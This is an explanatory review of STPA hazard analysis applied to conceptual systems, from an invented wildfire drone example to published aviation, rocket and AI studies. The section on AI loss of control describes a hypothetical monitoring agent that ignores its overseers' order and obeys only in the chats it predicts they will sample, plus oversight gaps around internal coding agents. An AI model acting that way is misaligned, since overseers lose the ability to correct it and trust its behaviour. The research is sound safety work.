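To fill the two empty rows, the team asks why an operator who can see that the tanker is there would approve the plan, and why an aircraft would enter the stretch without approval. An experienced operator might answer the first question by saying that the software already keeps the four aircraft apart, so people will assume it keeps them away from tankers too. One answer to the second is that the aircraft is low on energy and the shortest way home crosses the stretch. Neither answer involves a breakdown, but Thomas requires analysts to look for causes without failures as well as causes with them.

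Analysts propose solutions as soon as they fill in the patterns, before they look for detailed causes. A change to the control structure may deal with a group of loss scenarios at once. If it doesn't, they refine the patterns and propose solutions again. The simplest way to refine a pattern is to ask people who know the system, and Thomas gives examples from a real project in which this took less than 15 minutes. For a more thorough search, analysts go through a general model of a controller and consider its responsibilities, decision rules, process model, interpretation of feedback, current mode and other inputs.

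Thomas demonstrates the approach on the Mars Polar Lander, which crashed because its computer shut down the descent engines while it was still in the air. In the feedback pattern for this case, the lander is in the air but the touchdown signal does not show it. The analyst then supposes that the sensor is working as specified. Because the sensor reports a touchdown when it detects vibration above a certain level, the analyst can ask the engineers what else could make the legs vibrate that much during the descent. One answer is the deployment of the legs, which is what happened. Possible remedies include ignoring the sensors until late in the descent and filtering out very short signals.

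The engineers' answer in this case is an event in the mission. A vignette of the descent that mentioned when the legs deploy would have given the analyst the vital fact. The analyst can get the question from the pattern, but to answer it, somebody still has to know, or have written down, what happens during the descent.

Thomas claims that in every application, the approach has found critical loss scenarios that people had overlooked, including flaws in aircraft control systems that had already passed certification. The slides list 14 applications in aviation, space, nuclear power, cars and software, and an earlier version, *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios* (2024), gives the testing period as eight years. Instructors are still teaching the patterns, and an exercise at a STAMP Workshop (2026), named after the accident model behind STPA, applied them to a software service.

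The claims come from the person who developed the approach, and they are hard to assess without counts of what each analysis found and missed. Almost any careful second review of a system will reveal something new, so a fair test would give another team the same extra time without the patterns. Thomas acknowledges that the approach has more rules and takes longer to teach, and that whether it takes longer to carry out is unclear.

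The patterns help reviewers check for gaps. With three unsafe control actions and four patterns, the wildfire team has 12 boxes to fill for this one command, and a reviewer can see which are empty. Thomas also suggests that the structure could support mathematical proofs of coverage. Such a proof could show that the analysts had considered every part of the loop, but they might still have missed some reasons why a part could misbehave. The proof would also cover only the unsafe control actions they started with. If the vignette had no tanker, UCA-2 and its four boxes would not exist, so a reviewer would not see a gap.

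### Requirements for the wildfire system

The team now turns its findings into requirements. Some simply invert an unsafe control action, and others address a cause in a loss scenario. The requirements below are all part of the invented example.

| Requirement | Source | Does it depend on the vignette? |
|---|---|---|
| The operator must be able to confirm that a crewed aircraft has left a stretch before approving a plan that uses the stretch | UCA-2, LS-1 | Yes, on the tanker |
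| No uncrewed aircraft may cross a closed stretch, even to turn round | LS-2 | Yes, on the closure and the neighbouring stretch |
| An approval must identify one version of the plan, and the aircraft must not apply it to any other | LS-2 | No |
| The map must show the age of its images, and the operator must receive a warning when an open stretch has no aircraft | UCA-1 | Partly, on the crews who use the map |
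| A proposed plan must expire once any aircraft lacks the energy to fly it and land | UCA-3 | No |

The requirements that do not depend on the vignette would make sense for almost any group of aircraft that proposes plans to a person. The requirements about closed stretches and crewed aircraft are on the list because the vignette happens to include a tanker.

The requirements can also conflict. If no aircraft may ever cross a closed stretch, an aircraft short of energy may be unable to reach its landing site (hazard H-3). This conflict shows up in the analysis, but the fire service has to decide whether such an aircraft should cross the stretch or land where it is, or whether aircraft should keep a larger energy reserve so that the choice never arises.

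### Starting from the text of a concept

The wildfire team began with a vignette and had to work out the control structure, but analysts can also obtain the structure directly from the concept of operations. Fleming's MIT doctoral thesis, *Safety-driven early concept analysis and development* (2015), sets out a technique for this called Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis. Fleming and Leveson published a journal version, *Early Concept Development and Safety Analysis of Future Transportation Systems*, in 2016. Fleming objects that traditional hazard analysis is most effective late in development and rests on a model of accidents that leaves out much of the behaviour of modern systems.

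The analyst works out which part of a control loop each statement in the vignette describes, whether a controller, the thing it controls, a command or a source of feedback. The analyst then assembles these parts into a control model and checks it for problems. A loop may lack a part. A safety constraint may have nobody responsible for enforcing it, or two controllers may share the responsibility with no way to coordinate. Two controllers may also need the same information but receive it from different sources.

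The invented wildfire concept includes the statement "the aircraft divide the fire's edge among themselves." The controller is the planning software, the controlled process is the flight of the four aircraft, and the command is a route for each. The statement mentions no feedback, so the analyst asks how the software on one aircraft learns where the other three are, and what happens if two aircraft have different information. The statement "one operator will supervise all four aircraft" names a controller but no commands. Even before anyone wrote a vignette, the analyst would have had reason to ask who approves a new plan.

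This technique helps find omissions that affect every mission, and it doesn't require the analyst to invent anything. But it is limited to what the document covers, so if the concept of operations does not mention tankers, the model probably won't include one. A general statement also gives no distances or times, so the aircraft that turns round over the neighbouring stretch would be hard to find. It therefore makes sense to build the control model from the document first and then use vignettes to supply the contexts for each command.

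### Starting from exchanges between people and machines

Another approach focuses on the moments when a person and an autonomous system exchange information. In *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) argue for "left shifting" the analysis of how artificial intelligence can fail, which means doing it earlier in the project, during system design. They intend their method to supplement ordinary safety engineering and the study of human factors.

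The method has five steps. Analysts first draw a diagram of what each person and machine does, with a separate lane for each. They then identify every point where something passes from one lane to another. They apply a general list of possible failures to each of these exchanges, adapt the results to the system at hand, and trace each failure back to its causes and forward to its effects. Larwood and colleagues concentrate on the middle three steps and offer no fixed procedure for the tracing.

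The diagram uses a model of decision making in which a person or machine observes the situation, makes sense of it, decides and acts, in a repeating loop. The person and the machine each have their own loop, and the two may run at very different speeds. LaMonica and colleagues proposed these paired diagrams in 2022. Anything the machine passes to the person arrives at the person's "observe" stage, where it can be late, confusing or wrong.

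The analysts examine each exchange with two sets of questions. One is about intended use: does the person mean to use the machine's output in the way the designer intended? The possible answers are use, misuse, abuse and disuse. The other is about the machine's behaviour and has six parts:

- **Accuracy:** how likely is an acceptable response?
- **Bias:** is there a persistent pattern in the unacceptable responses?
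- **Variability:** does the same input always produce the same response?
- **Stability:** how much does the response change after a small change in the input?
- **Uncertainty:** how does the machine deal with inputs of differing reliability, and does it report how confident it is in its output?
- **Robustness:** does performance decline gradually near the limits of the conditions the machine was designed for?

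Larwood and colleagues test the method on an invented air traffic control system. An airport has installed an AI that recommends changes to the runway schedule so that one delay does not cause many others. An aircraft then requests an unplanned landing. The controller and the AI each assess the situation and work out where to fit the aircraft into the landing sequence. The controller can follow the AI's recommendation or use a different plan.

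The case was inspired by a real incident in December 2023. An aircraft that had declared a fuel emergency could have landed sooner than it did, but the controller missed the opportunity while dealing with what the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch called a "complex and high workload scenario". The case adds a fictional AI assistant, and the analysis covers how such an assistant could affect a controller in that position.

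The worked example concentrates on the moment when the controller looks at the recommended sequence. Larwood and colleagues identify three ways this could go wrong: the sequence may change frequently, the controller may be unable to understand it, or understanding it may take too long. They then give two possible causes of the second problem. One is that the data are close to the limits of what the AI was designed for, which is a failure of robustness. The other is that small changes in the input keep altering the sequence, which is a failure of stability.

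A recommendation that the controller cannot understand in time is, at the least, no help. If this happens repeatedly, the controller may start to ignore the AI altogether (disuse) or follow its recommendations without understanding them (misuse). Proposed remedies include training controllers in how far to trust the AI, watching for unusual patterns in how often they accept its advice, and having the system give a warning when it nears its design limits. Larwood and colleagues concede that those limits may be hard to detect.

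The behaviour questions are a useful addition to STPA, which treats software much like any other controller. In the invented wildfire system, the question about stability leads almost directly to LS-2. If a small shift in the fire can produce a new flight plan, the plan may change while the operator is reading it. An analyst using STPA could also find LS-2 by examining the command path, but would have less reason to think of a plan that keeps changing.

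The method also has weaknesses. None of the six behaviour questions directly addresses whether a person can understand the output in time, although Larwood and colleagues trace this problem in the most detail. They say the list is incomplete and analysts should extend it. The method also does not begin with losses, so analysts have no obvious reason to pursue one failure before another. Finally, it covers only exchanges that appear in the diagram. In the wildfire example, an analyst who looked only for exchanges with a machine would miss the important one, which is between two people, the operator and the tanker pilot.

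The time pressure in the airport case comes from the episode, not the diagram. A recommendation that takes a minute to understand may be acceptable when the runway is quiet, but it becomes dangerous when the aircraft waiting to land is running out of fuel.

### Possible causes without frequencies

All three methods produce possible causes of harm, requirements that would prevent them, and questions that nobody can answer yet. None of them estimates how often the harm would occur. The wildfire team can explain how an aircraft could end up in the tanker's path, but it has no basis for saying whether this would happen once a season or once a century.

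Leveson and Thomas see the absence of frequencies as a limit of early development, not a defect of STPA. They argue that nobody can know how likely a hazard is before a detailed design exists, or even afterwards if the system depends heavily on software. They cite an aviation guideline that sets a target of fewer than five losses of all wheel braking in ten million flights. Such a target was reasonable when brakes were almost entirely hardware with known failure rates, but Leveson and Thomas consider it impossible to verify now that software controls the brakes.

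Guessing a hazard's likelihood can be worse than leaving it out. Leveson and Thomas report that engineers on real projects have often dismissed hazards as extremely unlikely even though STPA found plausible ways for them to occur. Analysts can instead rank their findings by the seriousness of the possible losses, putting a hazard that can kill someone ahead of one that can only spoil the mission. But all three wildfire hazards can lead to a death, so the fire service can't use this ranking to decide which to deal with first if it can't afford every remedy. For that, it needs some idea of how often each hazard would occur, which has to come from another source.

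The open questions are often the most immediately useful result, because the team can pass each one to somebody who may know the answer. The invented wildfire analysis leaves four:

- How long after the pilot's call is a tanker still over the stretch? Tanker pilots could answer this.
- How does the operator cancel a plan after approving it? The supplier has to decide.
- How long can an aircraft circle before it must go home? The supplier can estimate this now and measure it later.
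- May an aircraft that is short of energy cross a closed stretch? The fire service has to decide, preferably before it signs the contract.

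## What published analyses of conceptual systems found

The wildfire analysis is invented and small, but researchers have published analyses of other systems that existed only as concepts, and some produced hundreds of findings. The analysts varied in how much of the mission they specified, from nothing to a real route between two airfields. Few had a finished system to compare their findings with.

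### One operator, several aircraft and no mission

Johnson, Kopeikin and colleagues (2021), in *Hazard Analysis for Human Supervisory Control of Multiple Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, analysed almost the same arrangement as the wildfire system, in which software plans the work of several uncrewed aircraft and one operator approves or denies each plan. Three of the four authors were at MIT, including Leveson, and the fourth worked for a US Army analysis centre, which also supported the research. Armies and companies want such systems because a person can supervise more aircraft than they can control directly. Early studies cited in the paper put the limits at about 12 aircraft under supervision and four or five under direct control.

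The authors wanted results that would apply to many similar systems, so they described no mission and made no restrictive assumptions about the surroundings of the aircraft or the operator. The losses they considered were loss of the mission, loss of human life or lasting health, and loss of equipment. One of the hazards they identified was an aircraft violating the separation standards. From this general model they obtained 130 loss scenarios (which they call causal scenarios), 65 design recommendations and 64 questions for the designers.

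Their published example is about an operator who approves a plan too late, when it no longer suits the mission. They give three loss scenarios for this:

- The plan was not urgent when the software proposed it. The situation then changed and made it urgent, but the system does not alert the operator.
- The software revises its plan so often that the operator cannot finish checking one version before the next arrives.
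- The plan goes out of date between the operator's approval and the moment the aircraft carry it out.

They list several possible reasons for the third. For example, the system may let operators approve plans long in advance, interference may delay the command on its way to the aircraft, or the operator may be unable to change a plan after approving it.

It follows that the system must alert the operator when a task becomes urgent, and that constant replanning must never leave the operator unable to respond. Each of these recommendations raises further questions, such as who must ensure that an approved command is still appropriate by the time the aircraft act on it.

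Much of this matches the invented wildfire analysis, in which a plan could change while the operator was looking at it or expire while it was pending. Johnson and colleagues found these problems without specifying a tanker, a fire or a place, so an analyst can find flaws in how people and software pass plans to each other without using a vignette. Like the wildfire team, they marked the fourth type of unsafe control action as not applicable, but their third loss scenario still led them to identify an approval that stays in force too long.

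The results are less useful to somebody who has to build a particular system. Johnson and colleagues write that the plan "will no longer fulfill the flight or mission objectives" instead of giving a specific context such as "while the tanker is over it". A designer cannot tell from this how late is too late, and one of the 64 questions has "TBD" where the length of a delay should be. Nothing in the published examples would prompt a designer to ask how the operator knows where a crewed aircraft is. The hazard of lost separation covers that case in principle, but an analysis that makes no restrictive assumptions about the environment has not necessarily considered every environment.

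The paper reports no comparison with a real system. In *STPA Hazard Analysis of Human Supervisory Control of Multiple Unmanned Aerials Systems*, an MIT thesis on the same kind of system, Johnson (2021) expects the recommendations to make such systems safer if designers apply them. This expectation is reasonable, but it is not evidence that the recommendations are the right ones.

### A second analysis of the same system

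In *Systems theoretic process analysis Applied to manned-unmanned teaming* (2019), Robertson studied an uncrewed aircraft that the US Air Force Research Laboratory hopes to develop as a wingman for crewed fighters. Robertson argued that earlier safety and security analyses of autonomous aircraft had concentrated on the reliability of components, and used STPA to include the interactions among them. Robertson was also concerned with security, because an enemy who obtained the aircraft's imagery or communications could make the mission fail and prepare a counterattack.

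STPA is awkward to apply to aircraft that work as a team, because analysts normally examine one command at a time. Kopeikin's *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers* (2024) extends the method to combinations of commands from several controllers, and directs analysts to gaps, overlaps, transfers and mismatches in authority.

In the invented wildfire system, a gap could occur if Aircraft 3 leaves its stretch because Aircraft 4 has agreed to take it over, but Aircraft 4 is short of energy and goes home. Either departure would have been safe if the other aircraft had stayed to map the stretch. An analyst using ordinary STPA could find this gap by adding the context "when no other aircraft is covering the stretch", but would have to think of it unprompted.

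The difficulty is the number of combinations. If four aircraft each choose once between two actions, there are 16 combinations, and if each chooses twice, there are 256. Kopeikin's procedure uses abstraction to keep the number manageable and automates part of the search.

Kopeikin applied the extended method to a case in which crewed and uncrewed aircraft work together, and found causal factors that "a past hazard analysis of the same system" had missed. That earlier analysis may have been Robertson's, since Leveson supervised both theses at MIT and their subjects match, but the abstract of Kopeikin's thesis does not name it.

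The comparison suggests that a method can limit the findings even when the system stays the same. A richer vignette might not have exposed the missing factors if the analysts had still examined each command separately. The comparison is weak evidence for the new method, though, because Kopeikin developed it and applied it to a system that had already been analyzed, when a second look with any method might have found something new. The new findings also do not show how many of the old ones the new method would have found by itself. An analyst would have to keep the method fixed and change the mission to learn what the vignette contributes.

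### A hypothetical rocket and three military scenarios

Analysts sometimes invent the system as well as its mission. *Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis of space launch vehicles* (Rising and Leveson, 2018) applies STPA to the vehicle design, launch safety system and upper-stage propulsion of a hypothetical two-stage rocket for small payloads.

Rising and Leveson argue that the long record of rocket accidents is becoming a poorer guide, which helps explain the use of a hypothetical rocket. Early accidents often came from electrical and mechanical failures, which engineers have learned to prevent, while software and interactions between components increasingly contribute to recent ones. Preliminary hazard analysis, the usual method early in development, relies heavily on accident data and lists of standard hazards from similar systems, so its estimates are of little use when a new system differs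 significantly from the old ones.

Their other argument is about timing. They cite an estimate that engineers make 70 to 80 percent of safety-related design decisions at the concept stage, which leaves only 20 to 30 percent by the time a launch company has enough detail for its first fault tree. A hypothetical rocket lets them show how an analysis could shape a design from the beginning. The example can teach engineers how to do the analysis, but it cannot test whether the analysis was complete, because the rocket will never fly.

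Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues (2021) described more of the mission in *Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management*, a study of artificial intelligence that helps people make decisions in air and missile defence. They were five master's students at the US Naval Postgraduate School, and they wrote the scenarios from their own knowledge. Two worked for the Missile Defense Agency and one was a serving Marine officer.

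One analysis started with a generic engagement and a list of hazards common to AI systems. The analysts then wrote three scenarios and paired each with one type of hazard. The ballistic missile defence scenario involved operators who did not trust the AI, the ship defence scenario involved poor training data, and the area defence scenario involved a bias between strategic and regional levels of command.

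This pairing makes the report easy to follow, but it makes it hard to tell whether a scenario revealed its hazard or only illustrated it. Poor training data and distrust could each affect all three kinds of defence. To know what the ship scenario contributed, a reader would need to see the other two types of hazard analysed in it as well.

Cruz and colleagues also sorted the failure modes into low, moderate and high overall risk, which most of the other analysts avoided. A ranking helps a programme manager decide where to spend money. But Leveson and Thomas's objection to guessing at likelihoods is especially strong here, because the team was analysing a new kind of AI without a long operating record.

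### Air taxis on a real route

Elizebeth, Chen and colleagues (2025) had far more outside help. *Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations based on STPA* covers electric air taxis that take off vertically and carry four to six passengers. The analysts came from the University of Warwick, and the UK Department for Transport funded the work. Their reviewers represented the UK's aviation regulator, its air traffic control provider, air taxi operators, landing site operators, manufacturers and helicopter pilots.

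Each air taxi has a pilot on board and cannot fly autonomously, but the analysis is still a useful comparison because the service is new and the mission is unusually concrete. The aircraft flies from London Heliport to Silverstone Aerodrome, in visual conditions and in airspace shared with other traffic. The team divided the operation into five phases, two before the flight and three during it, and drew a control structure for each. They did not examine the aircraft's design.

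The team found 317 unsafe control actions and gave 110 of them high priority. From those 110, it derived 377 causal factors and 432 requirements. After ranking the requirements and removing duplicates, it had 124 high-priority ones. Experts then found that existing regulations, policies and procedures did not cover 56 of these.

In one example, air traffic control clears an air taxi to continue at the wrong height or on the wrong route when other aircraft are close. This could happen if another aircraft has departed from its flight plan and neither the controllers nor the air taxi's crew know. The team therefore recommended a way to alert controllers when an aircraft's position, height or speed is not what they expect. Many other requirements are much more general, such as regular performance reviews for the staff who issue notices to pilots.

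The route is real, but the study doesn't describe a particular flight with specific weather, delays and traffic. Elizebeth and colleagues say their results would apply between any two licensed sites, which suggests that the choice of London and Silverstone mattered less than the five phases. The analysts also added conditions during the analysis. For example, the study assumes flight in visual conditions, but one unsafe control action involves ground staff giving an incorrect signal during a landing in low visibility.

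The review was less thorough than a reader would expect from the list of organisations. Group sessions worked well for the losses and control structures but less well for the later steps, so the team met the stakeholders separately. A single person carried out some of the reviews of the unsafe control actions and their causes, and the authors acknowledge that the results reflected that person's viewpoint.

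Experts also gave considerably different scores to the same unsafe control actions. The scores helped the team choose which 110 of the 317 actions to take through the final step of the analysis. The other 207 were left out of that step, so the scores affected which causes the team could find. The team addressed the disagreement with Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly varied inputs. This can show whether a ranking holds despite the disagreement, but not which expert was right.

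### AI systems that slip from human control

Two recent studies apply STPA to the worry that people could lose control of AI systems. Sean Fillingham is an author of both, but the studies specify their imagined systems quite differently.

In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI Systems*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) based their analysis on a single control loop, in which human controllers send commands to a process that contains an AI and receive information about what it does. They considered how an advanced AI could cause each part of the loop to fail. For example, the controllers might underestimate what the AI can do, or depend on it so heavily that they are unwilling to switch it off.

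The result is a table of causal factors that analysts of other systems can use as prompts. Barrett and colleagues do not claim it is complete. They considered only the period when a system is operating, and excluded both interactions among several AI agents and cases where people deliberately undermine control.

They then applied the table to an invented case. A messaging company, under a legal order, gives an intelligence agency access to the group chats of suspects. An AI agent reads the chats and reports any bomb plot to a human intelligence officer. Overseers check samples of the chats, including ones the agent did not report, and adjust the agent when they think it is performing badly.

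The case specifies each party's role and information, but no particular chat, day or plot, so it is a scenario, not a vignette. It still produces some specific sequences of events. In one, the overseers tell the agent always to report a certain term. The agent ignores the order because it would give the officers too many false alarms, and the overseers make matters worse by forcing the change through. In another, the agent can predict which chats the overseers will sample, and obeys them only in those.

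The authors found the table "straightforward to apply", and many of its rows fitted the case. This is a weak test, because the same team wrote both. They also narrowed the search by listing only one loss, a bomb exploding in a crowded area. False alarms come up in several places, but the case does not treat the wrongful investigation of an innocent person as a loss in its own right. An analyst who added that loss would have reason to examine the false alarms much further.

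*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) examines the internal use of AI models as coding agents, which write and run software with limited supervision, at the companies that develop the most capable models. These systems exist, but their owners keep the records private. The authors define loss of control in this setting as the point where people can no longer reliably limit, inspect, undo or stop the AI's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

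AI companies do not publish a concept of operations for their internal use of these agents, so the authors wrote one for a generic company, which they reconstructed from published safety frameworks, risk reports, laws and research. They assumed the company already had substantial safeguards, such as automated monitoring and human review of code, and listed the sources behind each assumption. Readers can therefore check the imagined company against those documents, but not against what any real company does.

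Carlucci and colleagues applied three methods to this company. The first, Fleming's technique for finding gaps in a concept of operations, identified about 50 points where the published descriptions were incomplete or inconsistent. For example, the descriptions name someone who may expand the use of a model before a full audit, but no one who may reduce it. Carlucci and colleagues note that such a person may exist without appearing in public documents.

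The second method was STPA, with the safety team, a software engineer and the AI agent as the three controllers. In one unsafe control action, the safety team shuts down a copy of the agent too late, after the copy has produced harmful output. The team may be waiting for permission, or the warning may be stuck in a queue.

The authors used a large language model to write loss scenarios for each unsafe control action, following Thomas's four patterns. It produced about 250 scenarios. The published table has 22 unsafe control actions, so there were about 11 scenarios per action, with nearly three for each pattern. The authors reviewed the scenarios by hand and judged them far too specific for such a simple control structure.

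A separate instance of the language model then sorted the 250 into broader types. The paper reports about 30 types, and its final table lists 35. One is procedural delay, in which a controller knows what to do but the organisation takes too long to allow it. In another, the important signal is lost among large amounts of routine data.

The shorter list is easier to use, but it leaves out circumstances that an engineer might need. "Procedural delay" could apply to a coding agent, a hospital or a fire service, and each would need a different remedy. The sorting also depends on which scenarios the language model grouped as similar. Carlucci and colleagues warn that using the model may have skewed which loss scenarios they considered, and they describe the types as candidates, not a complete list. Using the same kind of model to write and sort the scenarios could also lead to the same omissions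 at both stages.

Their third method was the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, which looks at how ordinary variations in people's and machines' work can combine to cause harm. It produced four patterns. In one, the company upgrades the agent overnight but leaves the monitoring tuned to the old model. In another, reviewers gradually come to judge the agent's new code against code it wrote earlier.

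Unusually, the authors also report two patterns they rejected, one because it was unrealistic given the safeguards they had assumed and the other because it was ordinary software quality management. These give readers some idea of how strictly the analysts filtered their findings, which a list of findings alone would not.

### Many findings and few checks

Five of the studies show how little the findings have in common beyond their number.

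| Study | What it specified | What it produced | What the authors compared it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson and colleagues | A general control structure, no mission | 130 loss scenarios, 65 recommendations, 64 questions | No comparison reported |
| Kopeikin | Crewed and uncrewed aircraft working together | Causal factors that an earlier analysis had missed | The earlier analysis |
| Elizebeth and colleagues | A real route in five phases | 377 causal factors and 432 requirements | Existing aviation rules |
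| Barrett and colleagues | One control loop, then an invented monitoring system | A table of causal factors | Their own invented case |
| Carlucci and colleagues | A generic company, from public documents | About 250 loss scenarios in 35 types, and the results of two other methods | Published evidence, for the first method only |

Counts of loss scenarios or causal factors are a poor measure of how much danger an analysis has uncovered. The same set of loss scenarios about coding agents can count as 250 or as 35, depending on how finely the analysts divide it. Finding 377 causal factors for an air taxi and 130 loss scenarios for a group of uncrewed aircraft therefore doesn't show that the air taxi is almost three times as dangerous.

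A list of hazards can also include events that could not happen or omit events that could. The comparisons in these studies provide little evidence about either error. A requirement missing from aviation rules gives regulators something new to consider, but the danger behind it may be slight. An analysis that finds more than an earlier one shows that the earlier one was incomplete, but the newer analysis may be incomplete too.

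Carlucci and colleagues came closest to checking their results against evidence. They searched research, investigative reporting and whistleblowers' accounts for evidence about the requirements from their first method, then marked each requirement as evidenced, violated or unknown. They say they have not confirmed that any of the hazards and patterns from the other two methods occur in practice. They also expect other analysts with the same documents to produce different control structures and hazards.

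Such checks are rare partly because a concept may never become a system, or may change so much during development that the old findings no longer apply. Also, if a designer acts on a loss scenario, the accident it describes should not happen, so it is hard to tell afterwards whether the warning was correct or unnecessary.

Omissions are easier to detect because they show up when a system has an accident that the analysis did not list. A team could find them by keeping its original findings and comparing every later incident with them. This would take little work, but somebody would have to preserve the findings for years, and the organisation would have to be willing to learn that its analysis was incomplete.

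Leveson, who helped develop STPA, wrote or supervised all the studies here of aircraft teams and of the rocket. The air taxi and AI studies come from other groups, which makes it more credible that outsiders can use the method and obtain many findings. It would take independent checks to establish whether those findings are correct.

At least one such check is possible now. Of the 56 gaps that Elizebeth and colleagues found in aviation rules, 27 also apply to helicopters, which have decades of operating records. Investigators could search those records for incidents that one of these 27 gaps contributed to. They could also look for helicopter accidents that could happen to an air taxi but whose causes are not among the 377 causal factors.

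## How the choice of vignette decides which hazards are found

The invented wildfire system is convenient for studying what a vignette contributes to an analysis because the team can change one condition in its log at a time and keep the rest the same.

### Stated, excluded and open conditions

A hazard arises only when several conditions hold at once. In the wildfire analysis, one route to a collision required all four of these conditions: a tanker was still over the stretch, the operator believed it had gone, the screen did not show the tanker's position, and a working radio link carried the operator's approval to the aircraft.

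The writer of a vignette can state a condition, rule it out or leave it open, and the baseline text does all three. It states that smoke hangs over the whole edge of the fire. It rules out a lost link by giving the aircraft a good one. It leaves open whether a helicopter might turn up, because it neither mentions one nor says the sky is otherwise empty.

If a vignette rules out a condition that a hazard needs, an analyst who keeps to the vignette cannot find the hazard. If the vignette leaves the condition open, an analyst can find the hazard only by supplying that condition. If the vignette includes every condition the hazard needs, the analyst must still work out how they combine to produce it.

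Leaving a condition out of a vignette usually does less damage than ruling it out, but a hazard becomes harder to find as more of the conditions it needs are left out. Suppose a hazard needs *k* conditions that the vignette leaves open, and an analyst has a chance *p* of thinking of each one, independently of the others. The chance of thinking of them all is *p*<sup>*k*</sup>. If *p* is one half (an invented figure), the analyst has a one in two chance of supplying one missing condition and a one in eight chance of supplying three. If the vignette rules out even one, the chance is zero. In practice, the chance probably falls less steeply as *k* grows, because thinking of one condition, such as a lost link, can lead the analyst to another, such as out-of-date positions on the screen.

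Exclusions are easy to miss because few are stated as exclusions. "The tanker arrives on time" describes an ordinary event, but it rules out a tanker that comes early. The general model that Johnson and colleagues used has no mission, so it excludes very little, but the analyst must supply almost every context.

If a vignette says the link is good, an analyst can still ask what would happen if it were not. That is a sensible question, but it creates a second vignette, and the team should record it as one. Otherwise a reviewer cannot tell which findings came from the original vignette and which came from an analyst changing its assumptions.

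### The wildfire vignette with conditions changed

The team now writes four altered versions, all invented. The first three each change one condition in the baseline, and the last changes three.

- **Link lost:** The radio link to all four aircraft fails two minutes before the tanker is due and stays down. The aircraft fly home, as the concept of operations requires.
- **Unscheduled helicopter:** No tanker comes. A crewed helicopter arrives low over the fire's edge, and nobody has told the operator to expect it.
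- **Shift handover:** Five minutes before the tanker is due, the operator hands over to the next one.
- **All three:** The link fails, the operators change over, and then the helicopter arrives. There is no tanker.

The baseline analysis produced LS-1 (the misunderstood "leaving") and LS-2 (the approval applied to the wrong plan). The altered versions add four more loss scenarios:

- **LS-3:** The shortest way home crosses the closed stretch, and an aircraft that has lost its link flies over it as the tanker arrives.
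- **LS-4:** The operator does not know about the helicopter and so closes no stretch. The helicopter descends towards an aircraft that is mapping normally.
- **LS-5:** The outgoing operator forgets to mention the closed stretch. The new operator sees that no aircraft is mapping it, reopens it and approves a plan that sends one in just as the tanker arrives.
- **LS-6:** After the link fails, the screen still shows the last positions it received. The outgoing operator knows they are old but does not say so. The helicopter pilot calls to ask where the uncrewed aircraft are, and the new operator answers from the screen. The pilot goes round by the route that the aircraft are taking home.

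The table considers only the conditions that change between versions.

| Loss scenario | Baseline | Link lost | Unscheduled helicopter | Shift handover | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LS-1: "leaving" taken as "left" | Can appear | Ruled out | Ruled out | Can appear | Ruled out |
| LS-2: approval applied to the wrong plan | Can appear | Ruled out | Ruled out | Can appear | Ruled out |
| LS-3: way home crosses the closed stretch | Ruled out | Can appear | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out |
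| LS-4: unknown helicopter meets a mapping aircraft | Only if the analyst adds a helicopter | Only if the analyst adds a helicopter | Can appear | Only if the analyst adds a helicopter | Ruled out |
| LS-5: closure forgotten at handover | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out | Can appear | Ruled out |
| LS-6: pilot directed by old positions | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out | Can appear |

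Adding complications to a vignette can hide hazards as well as reveal them. LS-1 and LS-2 both require the operator's approval to reach an aircraft, so neither can occur when the link fails. A team that chose the lost-link version because it seemed the most demanding would miss the problem with the word "leaving", which can kill someone when all the equipment is working.

LS-6 needs all three changes. If the link worked, the positions on the screen would be current. Without the handover, the operator would have watched the link fail and could warn the pilot. A tanker would keep to its announced stretch, so its pilot would have no reason to ask for a way round. Teams will therefore never find LS-6 by changing one condition at a time, but they will miss the other five if they write only the vignette that combines all three changes.

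The team's log also lists the scheduled tanker and the unscheduled helicopter as alternative levels of one condition, so no version of the vignette can contain both, although a real fire might easily have both. Nobody decided to leave this combination out of the analysis; the omission results from how the table was drawn up.

All six loss scenarios lead to H-1, in which an uncrewed aircraft flies too close to another aircraft. If the team's report listed only hazards, the list could be the same for every version, but the requirements would differ. LS-3 leads to a requirement for a way home that avoids closed stretches, LS-5 for a closure that the next operator cannot overlook, and LS-6 for a screen that marks old positions as old.

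### The question, the boundary and the ending

The tanker is in the baseline because the fire service asked whether one operator could keep four uncrewed aircraft clear of crewed ones. If it had asked whether four uncrewed aircraft could map a fire faster than one crewed aircraft, the writer would probably have left the tanker out. Because the question was about keeping aircraft apart, all six loss scenarios are about collisions, and none is about ground crews who trust an old map, although that could also kill people.

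Waugh argues more broadly that large scenarios built by selecting "important" features are "by their very nature biased towards particular solutions". A feature is important only in relation to some idea of what the system has to cope with, and whatever copes with it will then look good. In Waugh's field, for example, a test writer has to choose between the radars that a fighter is most likely to meet and the most advanced ones, and this choice could easily change which set of mission data looks better.

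The same thing could happen to the fire service. If a supplier drafts the vignette and considers distance and steep hills important, a more powerful radio will look like the main safety improvement, although it would do nothing about LS-1. Waugh regards the influence of early choices as a fundamental problem when scenarios inform decisions about what to buy, as they would for the fire service. Waugh argues this without testing it, and the paper is about testing aircraft, not hazard analysis. But the argument concerns how people select the input, a step that is much the same in both.

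The boundary that analysts draw around the system also affects which hazards they find. The University of York's *Identifying hazards*, guidance on robots and autonomous systems in healthcare, warns that studying only the technology and its main task gives quite a different view from also studying the clinical setting and the other work going on there. In its example, staff officially do not accept spoken orders for medication. Enforcing this rule could delay treatment or lead staff to work around the system, and a vignette in which everybody follows the rule would hide this problem.

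In the wildfire example, the team might draw the boundary at the screen that displays the live map, require the map to show the age of its images, and treat the problem as solved. But outside that boundary, a crew leader could photograph the screen, drive for half an hour and then rely on the photograph. The photograph was up to date when the leader took it, but nothing on the phone warns that it no longer is.

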